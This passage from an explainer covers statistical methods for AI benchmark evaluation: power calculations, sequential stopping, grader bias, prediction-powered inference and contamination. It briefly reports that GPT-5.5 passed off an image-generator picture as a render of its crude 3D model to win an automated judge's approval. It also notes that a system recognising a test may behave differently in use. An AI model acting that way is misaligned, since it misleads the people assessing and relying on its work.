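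An example of such planning is *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which compares models' answers through the chat and developer interfaces. The researchers wanted to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, and their software calculated that they needed 796 responses per condition. (The formula above gives 794 because the software used a slightly different variance, which applies if the two rates are equal.) They noted that the calculation assumed independent observations and that their repeated measurements were not independent.

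When cases come in related groups, the number needed is n times the design effect. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect is 1.8, so 464 cases become 836. The additional cases have to come from new groups. In a comparison, the design effect depends on the correlation between the case-by-case differences within each group.

### Miller's power analysis

Miller gives a formula that also allows for repeated runs:

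n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + μ_A/R_A + μ_B/R_B)/δ².

ω² is the variance, across cases, of the difference between the two systems' chances of passing. μ_A and μ_B are the systems' average run-to-run variances, and R_A and R_B are their numbers of runs per case. When each system runs once per case, the bracket equals q − δ².

In Miller's worked example, an evaluator wants to detect a difference of three percentage points between two systems. Each system's chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the systems. The evaluator reads the probability of the right answer directly, so there is no run-to-run variance. Miller sets ω² to 1/9 and gets 969 questions. He concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000.

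The value 1/9 seems to be a mistake. Each system has a variance of 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. That gives 727 questions. The assumption about the runs matters far more, because it no longer holds for most leading systems. If each system instead answers every question once, μ is 1/6 for both, and the test needs 3,634 questions. Ten runs per question would reduce that to 1,018. Miller's recommended number of questions is therefore about right for ten runs per question but much too low for one.

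A second example uses the formula to find the smallest detectable difference for a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Miller finds that going from one run per question to ten lowers this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With ω² = 1/12, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8, and even unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.7. Repetition helped less in the coding study described earlier. An evaluator can estimate ω² and μ from earlier results with several runs per case. If the cases are related, Miller recommends sampling whole groups for such a pilot.

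If a claim is only about the fixed benchmark, ω² drops out of the formula, and enough repeated runs can give any desired precision. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about 9 runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

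### What current benchmarks can detect

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89. Solving the formula for shared cases for δ gives

δ = √(7.85 × q/(n + 7.85)).

| Discordant tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 points | 9.0 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 11.0 points |
| 20% | 5.6 points | 12.7 points |

These figures are for one comparison, chosen in advance, with one run per task. Accounting for the grouping of SWE-bench tasks by project would raise them somewhat.

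Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, put the smallest detectable difference at about 6.3 points when they test all pairs among the leading agents at once. The largest gap between adjacent agents in SWE-bench Verified's top ten is 1.4 points. With 10% discordant tasks, detecting that gap would take about 4,000 tasks, and detecting a more typical gap of 0.4 points would take about 49,000. More tasks alone might not settle the order, because the benchmark's tests accept some wrong patches, and the share wrongly accepted varies between agents by about two points.

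The same 500 tasks were more useful for telling agents apart when their pass rates differed more. In September 2024 the top ten agents spanned 19.2 points and split into three distinguishable groups, whereas the current top ten span 3.6 points and form one group.

Many agent benchmarks are much smaller. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, analysed seven of them with results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the exact version of McNemar's test, the smallest gap that can be significant at the 5% level is six disagreements, all in favour of the same system, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is 0.03 and 2 × (1/2)⁵ is 0.06. On a benchmark of n cases, no gap below 6/n can therefore be significant. Srinivasan and Menzies also used simulations to find the true difference that each benchmark detects with 80% power.

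| Benchmark | Tasks compared | Smallest gap that can be significant | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 points | 12.2 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 points | 30.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 points | 24.9 points |
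| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst of the 32 evaluated agents were 15.2 points apart, too small a gap for any pair to differ significantly. A rough calculation would have shown this risk before anyone paid for the runs.

On the SWE-bench subset, the leading agent cost $171 to run and another cost $34. The cheaper agent scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a buyer still doesn't know whether the leading agent is worth the higher price. Each attempt at a task cost $3.31 on average, so comparing two agents on 464 tasks would cost about $3,100. Detecting a one-point difference, if exactly one of the two agents passed on 15% of tasks, would take 11,766 tasks and cost about $78,000.

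### Adding cases until the result looks good

If an evaluator tests repeatedly as results come in and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, the chance of finding a difference between two equally good systems rises above 5%. This happens, for example, when an evaluator gets a p-value of 0.08 after 200 cases, then runs another 100 and tests again. The p-value drifts up and down as cases are added, even when the systems are equally good, so each extra test is another chance for it to fall below 0.05. With two equally spaced tests the error rate is about 8%, with five it is 14% and with ten it is 19%.

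Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models, checked 200 times during an evaluation of 2,000 cases. Standard methods, including a correction for the number of pairs, produced at least one false difference in 30% to 51% of simulations. With a single planned check, the rate was below 4%. With enough repeated checks, the false-positive rate can approach 100%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports rates above 90% in simulated opinion surveys that continued to 100 million respondents.

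Confidence intervals have the same problem. An ordinary interval has its stated coverage only if the number of cases is fixed in advance (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Readers can't easily spot the problem in published data, because they need to know how the researchers decided to stop, which researchers rarely report (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024). Adding cases for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a larger budget, doesn't cause this problem.

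### Designs that allow early stopping

An evaluator who wants to check the results before all the cases have run can use a *group sequential* design, which fixes the number of looks in advance and applies a stricter cutoff at each one. With five looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method requires the gap to exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The comparison that needed 464 cases would then need up to about 570, though it will often stop well before that if the difference is real.

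Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used this method to compare pairs of leading models on questions about images. When the models differed by more than two points, the test usually saved at least 60% of the cases. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the whole benchmark. To save cases on close pairs, they also let the evaluation stop once the models were clearly within two points of each other. They report that their method separated 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 cases. The comparison slightly favors their method, which could use all of the roughly 14,400 cases.

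*Anytime-valid* methods go further and allow a look after every case, with no fixed end. One version works like a bet:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that system B is better than system A.
2. On every case, the gambler stakes a fixed share of the money, say half. If only B passes, the money grows by that share. If only A passes, it shrinks by that share. Otherwise it stays the same.
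3. If B is no better than A, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1/20.
4. The evaluator can therefore declare B better as soon as it reaches $20, with an error rate of at most 5%.

In the comparison of A and B on 200 cases, B won 15 of the discordant cases and lost 5. A gambler starting with $1 who staked half their money on B each time would have ended with $1 × 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about $13.70. No other fixed share would have done better, so we could not yet declare a winner by this method, although we could by McNemar's test.

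A test that allows stopping at any time therefore has less power than one planned for a fixed size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) measures the difference in a simulated school trial. By the time each group had 400 pupils, an anytime-valid test had detected a real effect in 48% of trials, whereas an ordinary test planned for that size would have detected it in about 81%. However, the anytime-valid test had a false-positive rate of about 2% over 100 looks, compared with 37.6% for the ordinary test repeated at each look.

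Leaderboards with many models can still require far fewer cases, because most models score well below the top. Khosravi and Huo identified the top three of 395 models on MMLU with 6.2% of the full evaluation, but needed 31% when they compared only the twenty best models. Research in this area consistently finds that models with similar scores take more cases to separate, and the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that they may need almost the full benchmark.

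A third approach is to stop when the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a UK AI Security Institute tool that does this with Bayesian intervals. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten runs per item, it skipped 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. The comparison with ten runs per item overstates the tool's benefit, because later runs of an item often add little. The tool aims for an interval five points wide, but GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are too few to reach that for a score near 50%, unless the model's chance of passing barely varies between questions. The tool probably ended that evaluation under a second rule, which is to stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

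Stopping for precision is much safer than stopping for significance, but near 0% and 100% a chance run of identical results makes the interval narrow too soon. Pilditch's tool uses a stricter stopping rule when the measured rate is below 1%, to avoid missing a rare success at a dangerous task, but not when the rate is near 100%. An evaluator studying rare failures should therefore measure the failure rate instead of the pass rate.

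### Getting more from a fixed budget

Evaluators often have a fixed budget and want the narrowest interval it allows. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider an evaluation with five planned runs of each of 880 LiveCodeBench coding tasks, 4,400 runs in total, but a budget for only 1,100. Their method runs every task once, runs 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, and counts how often the two runs disagree. If they rarely disagree, the missing runs would probably have given the same results too, and the interval can be narrow.

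Whatever the 4,400 outcomes are, a 95% interval contains their average in at least 95% of random selections. This guarantee does not extend to new tasks. If repeated runs of a task always give the same outcome and the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded results from 16 model configurations. For 15 of them, it gave narrower intervals than 1,100 runs drawn at random from the 4,400, with a median reduction of 30.6%. An interval four points wide required a median of 1,100 runs instead of 1,760. The estimates were also much closer to the full score, but that gain comes from running every task once, which most evaluators do anyway. The second runs mainly provide evidence that the estimate is precise. Without them, the interval was 56% wider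 than with random sampling.

The method did badly elsewhere. It gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 settings when each run consisted of up to two attempts by an agent, and in 27 of 528 when each run had up to 1,000 responses. Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats also made the LiveCodeBench intervals about 30% wider than random sampling did. The method is a good choice for single answers from a consistent model, but the results don't support using it for agents.

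Dropping weak systems early helps when the budget has to cover many. Srinivasan and Menzies tested *successive halving*, which spends the same amount on each remaining system, drops the worse half and repeats. Evaluating all 34 agents on the SWE-bench subset cost about $5,400. Successive halving needed $354 for an 80% chance of picking an affordable agent that the full data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. That target is lenient, because such a small benchmark can't separate agents with similar pass rates. Even with a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the actual best only 60.5% of the time.

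### Many cheap cases or a few realistic ones

Planning by the sample-size formulas alone favours cheap cases, because the formulas include the number of cases but not their relevance. Suppose a budget pays for either 5,000 short questions or 100 realistic tasks, and the system passes about 80% of either kind. The standard error is 0.6 points for the questions and 4.0 for the tasks. But if the developer cares about the realistic tasks, the score on the questions is also biased by the difference between the two true rates. The questions give the better estimate only if that difference is less than about 4 points. In general, a very large cheap set is better when its bias is smaller than the standard error of the realistic set.

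Estimating the bias requires running some realistic tasks, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. Using short questions is easier to justify for comparing two versions of a model, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out. It is less so when the versions differ in something that short questions don't test, such as how well they recover from mistakes in a long task.

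Leaving out expensive cases can also distort the results. Some methods save money by choosing tasks of medium difficulty, which best distinguish between agents. On the SWE-bench subset, Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt and the medium ones $2.59. An evaluator who ran only medium tasks would have underestimated the cost of running an agent on the full set by 20%.

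For rare failures, a well-designed case can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary ones. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,670 ordinary prompts per system. Kaur considers a skilled attack that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single unsuccessful attempt is nine times as likely if the model is safe. Equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. The attack's success rates are invented for illustration, and an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models would provide no evidence.

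Evaluators can also get more information from each realistic case by recording more than a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues rescored ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Pass-or-fail grades against the median human did not distinguish the top ten models, but the contest scores from the same runs separated them into three groups. This works only where the task has a natural measure of quality, such as speed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tests already compute such a measure, compare it with a threshold and then discard it.

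## What to report, and which errors the interval leaves out

Readers can compute an interval for a published score, or test it against another score, if the evaluator publishes enough data. A score of 81% isn't enough even for Wilson's formula, which needs the counts, such as 162 passes in 200 cases. The interval accounts only for chance. A lenient grader or an unrepresentative choice of cases can move the score by more than the interval's width, so readers also need to know how the evaluator chose and graded the cases.

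### What to print beside the score

1. The number of passes and the number of cases, with any cases the evaluator dropped and the reason.
2. The target, meaning these cases only or a wider set, and which wider set.
3. The number of runs per case and the number of groups of related cases.
4. The confidence level of the interval and the method behind it.
5. The grader (a program, a person or another model) and how often it was wrong on a sample that someone checked.
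6. The number of systems, prompts and settings the evaluator tried, because the best of many scores is usually too high.

For the physics test, this fits into a short paragraph:

> GPT-6 Astra, in Codex with web access, solved 49 of 50 problems (98%). The 95% Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6% for its true pass rate on problems that experts recruited in the same way would submit. The interval doesn't account for links between problems in the set. Astra ran once on each problem. We graded against the experts' answers and asked the experts to recheck disputed ones. We tested five agents, each with and without web access.

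Evaluators easily overlook dropped cases. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covers all 122 tasks but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If a model averages 50% on 113 tasks, scoring 0% or 100% on the other nine would lower or raise its average by 3.7 points, which is a large part of a 5.5-point lead.

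*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the same problem with the earlier Claude Fable 5. When the model's safeguards blocked a prompt, some evaluators counted a failure, and others retried the prompt on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The two rules could therefore give plain pass rates up to about eight points apart.

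A file with the result of every run on every case is more useful than any summary, because readers can use it to run a paired test against another system, compute a clustered standard error, or drop a case they think is faulty.

### Bars that show one standard error

Many charts of AI scores have error bars that extend one standard error each way. For a roughly normal estimate, such a bar contains the true rate in about 68% of repetitions, but people tend to read it as almost certain to contain the true rate. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* advises readers to double the width of these bars before comparing models. If two bars of one standard error just touch, and the scores are independent, the difference has a p-value of about 0.16. A gap between such bars is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless the gap is wide.

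Charts often don't make clear what their error bars show. Arawjo found that Scale AI's leaderboard calls them only a "range". Anthropic labelled some of its bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could mean a standard error or an interval at any confidence level. The wording also suggests that the resampling kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars show uncertainty about the fixed-benchmark rate. Arawjo found 95% intervals only in a chart by the evaluation group METR.

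A rough calculation can usually show whether a reported ± figure is one standard error or a 95% interval. Epoch AI's 0.55 ± 0.03 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, discussed earlier, estimates the population rate. With 16 runs on 198 questions, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, and it is 3.1 points if the intraclass correlation is 0.74, the median in the coding study. So the ±3 points is almost certainly one standard error, and the 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 49% to 61%.

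Error bars on a bar chart can mislead even when they are correctly labelled. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), in which viewers thought values inside the coloured bar were more likely than values just above it, and treated the end of the error bar as a sharp cutoff. Arawjo proposes a band that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out towards the ends of the 99.9% interval.

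### What papers do and what NIST asks for

Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% ran any statistical tests, according to Arawjo's post. Arawjo's longer paper describes the same 16% as the share with any statistics, so it isn't clear whether the 16% includes papers with error bars but no tests. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that the methods already exist and that adoption is uneven. Software may be part of the reason. When Arawjo looked, the evaluation tools Weave and promptfoo did not compute any uncertainty, so developers had to do it separately.

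NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, whose last part covers analysis and reporting. Princeton researchers describe that part in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft distinguishes variation in the model's answers from variation in the choice of test items, and warns that the prompt format and test environment may add variation that the analysis misses. It suggests publishing results for single items as well as totals, and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. It also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

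The Princeton group had tested 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. It asked NIST to recommend running each task several times and reporting the variation between runs on each task, and the worst outcomes as well as the average. The variation matters because a developer can work around failures only if they always occur on the same tasks.

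According to Future Ethics, NIST's other document from early 2026, on statistical models, warns that evaluators often compute an interval with a method that doesn't fit the rate they are estimating. Neither NIST nor others have said much about which formula to use. Arawjo writes that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask for confidence intervals, and for "error mitigation" when a language model does the grading, but that such calls often don't name methods. Guidance on automated evaluations from the international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results. A newer NIST draft, put out for comment in November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026), concerns a different kind of study, on how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it.

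### Auditing a score of 41.3%

In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort on the Remote Labor Index. The index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

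A reader can calculate the interval from the pass rate and the number of projects. The index has 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so a pass rate of 41.25% means 99 passes and a 95% Wilson interval of 35.2% to 47.6%. If some projects came from the same client or freelancer, the interval should be wider.

The count is inferred, and 90 passes out of 218 would also round to 41.3%. A total of 218 is plausible because *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted the evaluation of the earlier Fable 5 after 218 projects. The interval for Fable 5.2 would hardly change, since 90 out of 218 gives 35.0% to 47.9%.

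The missing projects mattered more for Fable 5, which had a score of 16.1% at the time, or 35 of 218. Failing all 22 missing projects would have lowered its score to 14.6%, and passing them all would have raised it to 23.8%. The index's makers pointed out that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, which makes the upper figure very unlikely. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which fits 38 of 240, so Fable 5 apparently later passed three of the 22.

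Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A lead of 20 points is nearly five standard errors, even if one treats the scores as coming from separate sets of projects. Luck in the choice of projects doesn't explain a gap that large, so the remaining questions are whether the three systems worked under the same conditions and who graded them.

Test conditions on this index can differ a lot. In its own evaluations, the Center for AI Safety allowed each project up to 24 hours and $50, but raised the budget to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. It also added a critic agent that reviews the work and sends it back for revision, which improved results. The score therefore describes a model with a particular budget and set of tools. To compare 41.3% with 21%, or with Fable 5's 15.8%, a reader needs to know the budget, the tools and the number of attempts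 behind each figure. It would also help to know how many effort settings Anthropic tried.

The grader could matter even more. The Center uses human graders, but it also built and tested a model-based replacement that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The Center set this judge's threshold to match human graders on four older models, but the judge then accepted far too much of the work from two newer models.

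| Models | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was crude. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the difference, and the Center says that a judge who can't use the software reliably will miss it.

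### How a grader's errors enter the score

Let s be the share of correct answers that a grader passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The expected score is

s × p + f × (1 − p).

If a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, a system with a true rate of 60% has an expected pass rate of 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%. Running more cases narrows the interval around 65%, which makes it less likely to include 60%.

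| Cases | Interval for a score of 65% | Share of intervals that contain the true 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.3% to 73.6% | 83% |
| 500 | 60.7% to 69.1% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 62.9% to 67.1% | 0.4% |

This grader's two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 80%. It scores systems below that rate too high and systems above it too low, so a system with a true rate of 95% scores 91%. It also makes differences look smaller, so a true gap of ten points between two systems becomes 7.5 points.

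Human graders and answer keys have error rates too. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. Rechecking helps, but rechecking only the failures can raise the score and not lower it, so a fair check also includes a random sample of passes.

If s and f are known, one can solve the equation above for the true rate:

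p = (score − f)/(s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Here it gives (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. Applying it to both ends of the interval for 2,000 cases gives 57.2% to 62.8%. The corrected interval is wider because dividing by 0.75 also magnifies the sampling error.

In practice, someone has to estimate s and f by grading answers by hand. If people check 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is

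√(score × (1 − score)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/100 + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/100)/(s − f),

or 3.1 points, and the interval runs from 54% to 66%. Nearly four fifths of the variance now comes from the 200 hand-graded answers, so grading more of those would help much more than running more cases.

The correction also requires values of s and f that hold for the system under test, and a judge's f can differ a lot between models. The freelance judge passed about 3% of all projects by the older models, so it can't have passed much more than 3% of the unacceptable ones. For GPT-5.5, it must have passed at least (17.9 − 6.25)/(100 − 6.25), or 12%, of the unacceptable projects, even if it passed every acceptable one. So f was at least four times as high for GPT-5.5, and a correction with the old value would have removed only a small part of the bias. If a judge with f = 12% and s = 100% had produced Fable 5.2's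 41.3%, the true rate would be about 33%, which is below the Wilson interval.

The judge did rank the models almost correctly: its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90. The Center concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work a system can do. That seems right for systems as far apart as these, but the judge may not reliably rank systems that are closer together.

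### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, corrects for a judge without separate estimates of s and f. People grade a random subset of the answers from the system under test, and the judge grades all of them. The estimate is

average judge score on the answers that only the judge graded
+ average of (human score − judge score) on the answers that both graded.

Suppose people grade 200 of the 2,000 answers. With the error rates above, the judge will typically fail 6 correct answers and pass 16 wrong ones among the 200. The average difference is (6 − 16)/200, or −5 points, so the estimate is 65% − 5 points = 60%.

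Its standard error is

√(variance of judge scores/1,800 + variance of differences/200),

which is 2.6 points, so the interval is about 55% to 65%. The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points. To get down to 2.6 without the judge, people would have to grade about 360 answers. The saving is real but modest, and it depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. Arawjo suggests that PPI is worthwhile if the squared correlation between them is at least 0.4 (here it is 0.59) and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo's software also refuses to apply the correction with fewer than 15 human grades.

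Many researchers instead have people grade a sample, report that the judge agrees well with those grades, and then test the judge's raw scores as if people had assigned them. In the example, the judge agrees with people on 89% of answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.77, a value conventionally called "substantial". The interval computed from the judge's raw scores on 2,000 cases still misses the true rate in more than 99% of evaluations.

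A comparison between two systems avoids this bias only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers, more confident answers and answers they wrote themselves. Suppose systems A and B both have a true rate of 60%, and the judge passes 95% of right answers from either system. B writes longer answers, so the judge passes 30% of its wrong answers but only 20% of A's. B's expected score is then 69% and A's is 65%. With 2,000 separate cases for each system, a test at the 5% level would find a significant difference in about three quarters of evaluations, although the true rates are equal.

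Arawjo simulated such tests and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a noisy judge's random errors hide its bias, while a judge with little random error produces standard errors small enough to make even a slight bias significant. For pass/fail scores and Cohen's kappa, the risk also remained at high agreement. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a clearly significant result that was entirely false, even though the imagined researchers had combined several judges, kept a separate validation set and had two people grade a random subset.

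Arawjo concludes that nobody should ever run a statistical test on raw judge scores. The evidence supports this rule when the difference between systems is small. The rule may be too strict when the difference is much larger than any plausible difference in the judge's errors, but an evaluator needs some human grades to know what is plausible.

### Cases unlike those in use

A perfect grader doesn't help if the cases differ from the work people care about. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead its index of capabilities. An interval around their index scores, however narrow, would not have predicted this result.

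When the evaluator knows how the cases differ from use, reweighting can remove part of the bias. Suppose a benchmark has 400 short tasks and 100 long ones, and a system passes 90% of the short and 40% of the long. The plain pass rate is 80%. If half the tasks in use are long, the relevant rate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.

With weights w for the types of task, the standard error of the reweighted pass rate is √(sum of w² × p̂(1 − p̂)/n over the types). Here it is 2.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the plain pass rate with the same fixed mix of tasks, because 100 tasks now carry half the weight. Reweighting assumes that the long tasks in the benchmark resemble the long tasks in use, and it can't correct for a kind of task that the benchmark lacks.

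### Cases the model saw in training

Public benchmarks end up on the internet, and developers train models on text from the internet. If a model has memorised a share c of the cases and passes the rest at its true rate p, its expected score is

p + c × (1 − p).

A model with a true rate of 60% that has memorised a tenth of the cases will score about 64%.

Writing new cases of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops can reveal inflation, but with 500 old cases this check would probably miss an inflation of 4 points. The old score has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the smallest drop that the comparison can detect with 80% power is 6 points even with an unlimited number of new cases, and nearly 9 points with 500.

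A paired check works better. The evaluator rewrites each old case with different names and numbers and runs the model on both versions. If the model gets different results on 10% of the pairs, about 480 pairs are enough to detect a 4-point drop. The new versions have to be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee.

Outsiders can rarely measure c directly, since developers seldom publish their training data. The surest remedy is to keep the cases secret. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on hidden datasets, at first in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it promises not to let any model train on them (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Scale AI also held back the 600 questions of DualChem, a chemistry benchmark meant to help governments assess risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through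 CAISSI partnership*. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the cases for faulty questions or wrong answer keys.

Secret cases don't solve every problem of this kind, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

### When the bias is larger than the interval

All this supports the objection that error bars can make a score look more trustworthy than it is. If the grader is lenient and the cases are unrepresentative, the interval reflects only the smallest of the errors. In the grading example, someone who reads "65%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 67%" will probably be more confident in a wrong answer than someone who reads "about 65%".

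The objection is right about what readers will do, and for large automated benchmarks it may often be right about which error is larger. The typical total error of a score is

√(bias² + SE²).

With a grading bias of 5 percentage points and 2,000 cases, the root-mean-square error of the pass rate is 5.1 points. Running 6,000 more cases reduces it to 5.0. Having people grade 200 of the answers and applying prediction-powered inference (PPI) reduces it to 2.6.

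Readers need the standard error to compare sampling error with bias. The comparison shows when money would be better spent on improving the grader than on adding cases. Leaving out the interval doesn't reduce the bias, and readers who see only "65%" get no warning of any error. On a benchmark of 50 or 100 cases, sampling error may well be larger than the bias.

A better answer to the objection is to report a second range that allows for the bias. Suppose the evaluator has no human grades for this system but assumes, from experience with similar graders, that s is between 90% and 100% and f between 10% and 25%. The lowest true rate consistent with a score of 65% is then (0.65 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 53%, and the highest is (0.65 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 69%. Using the ends of the 63% to 67% interval in place of the 65% score widens the range to between 51% and 71%. Anyone who disagrees with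 the assumed values of s and f can recalculate with others.
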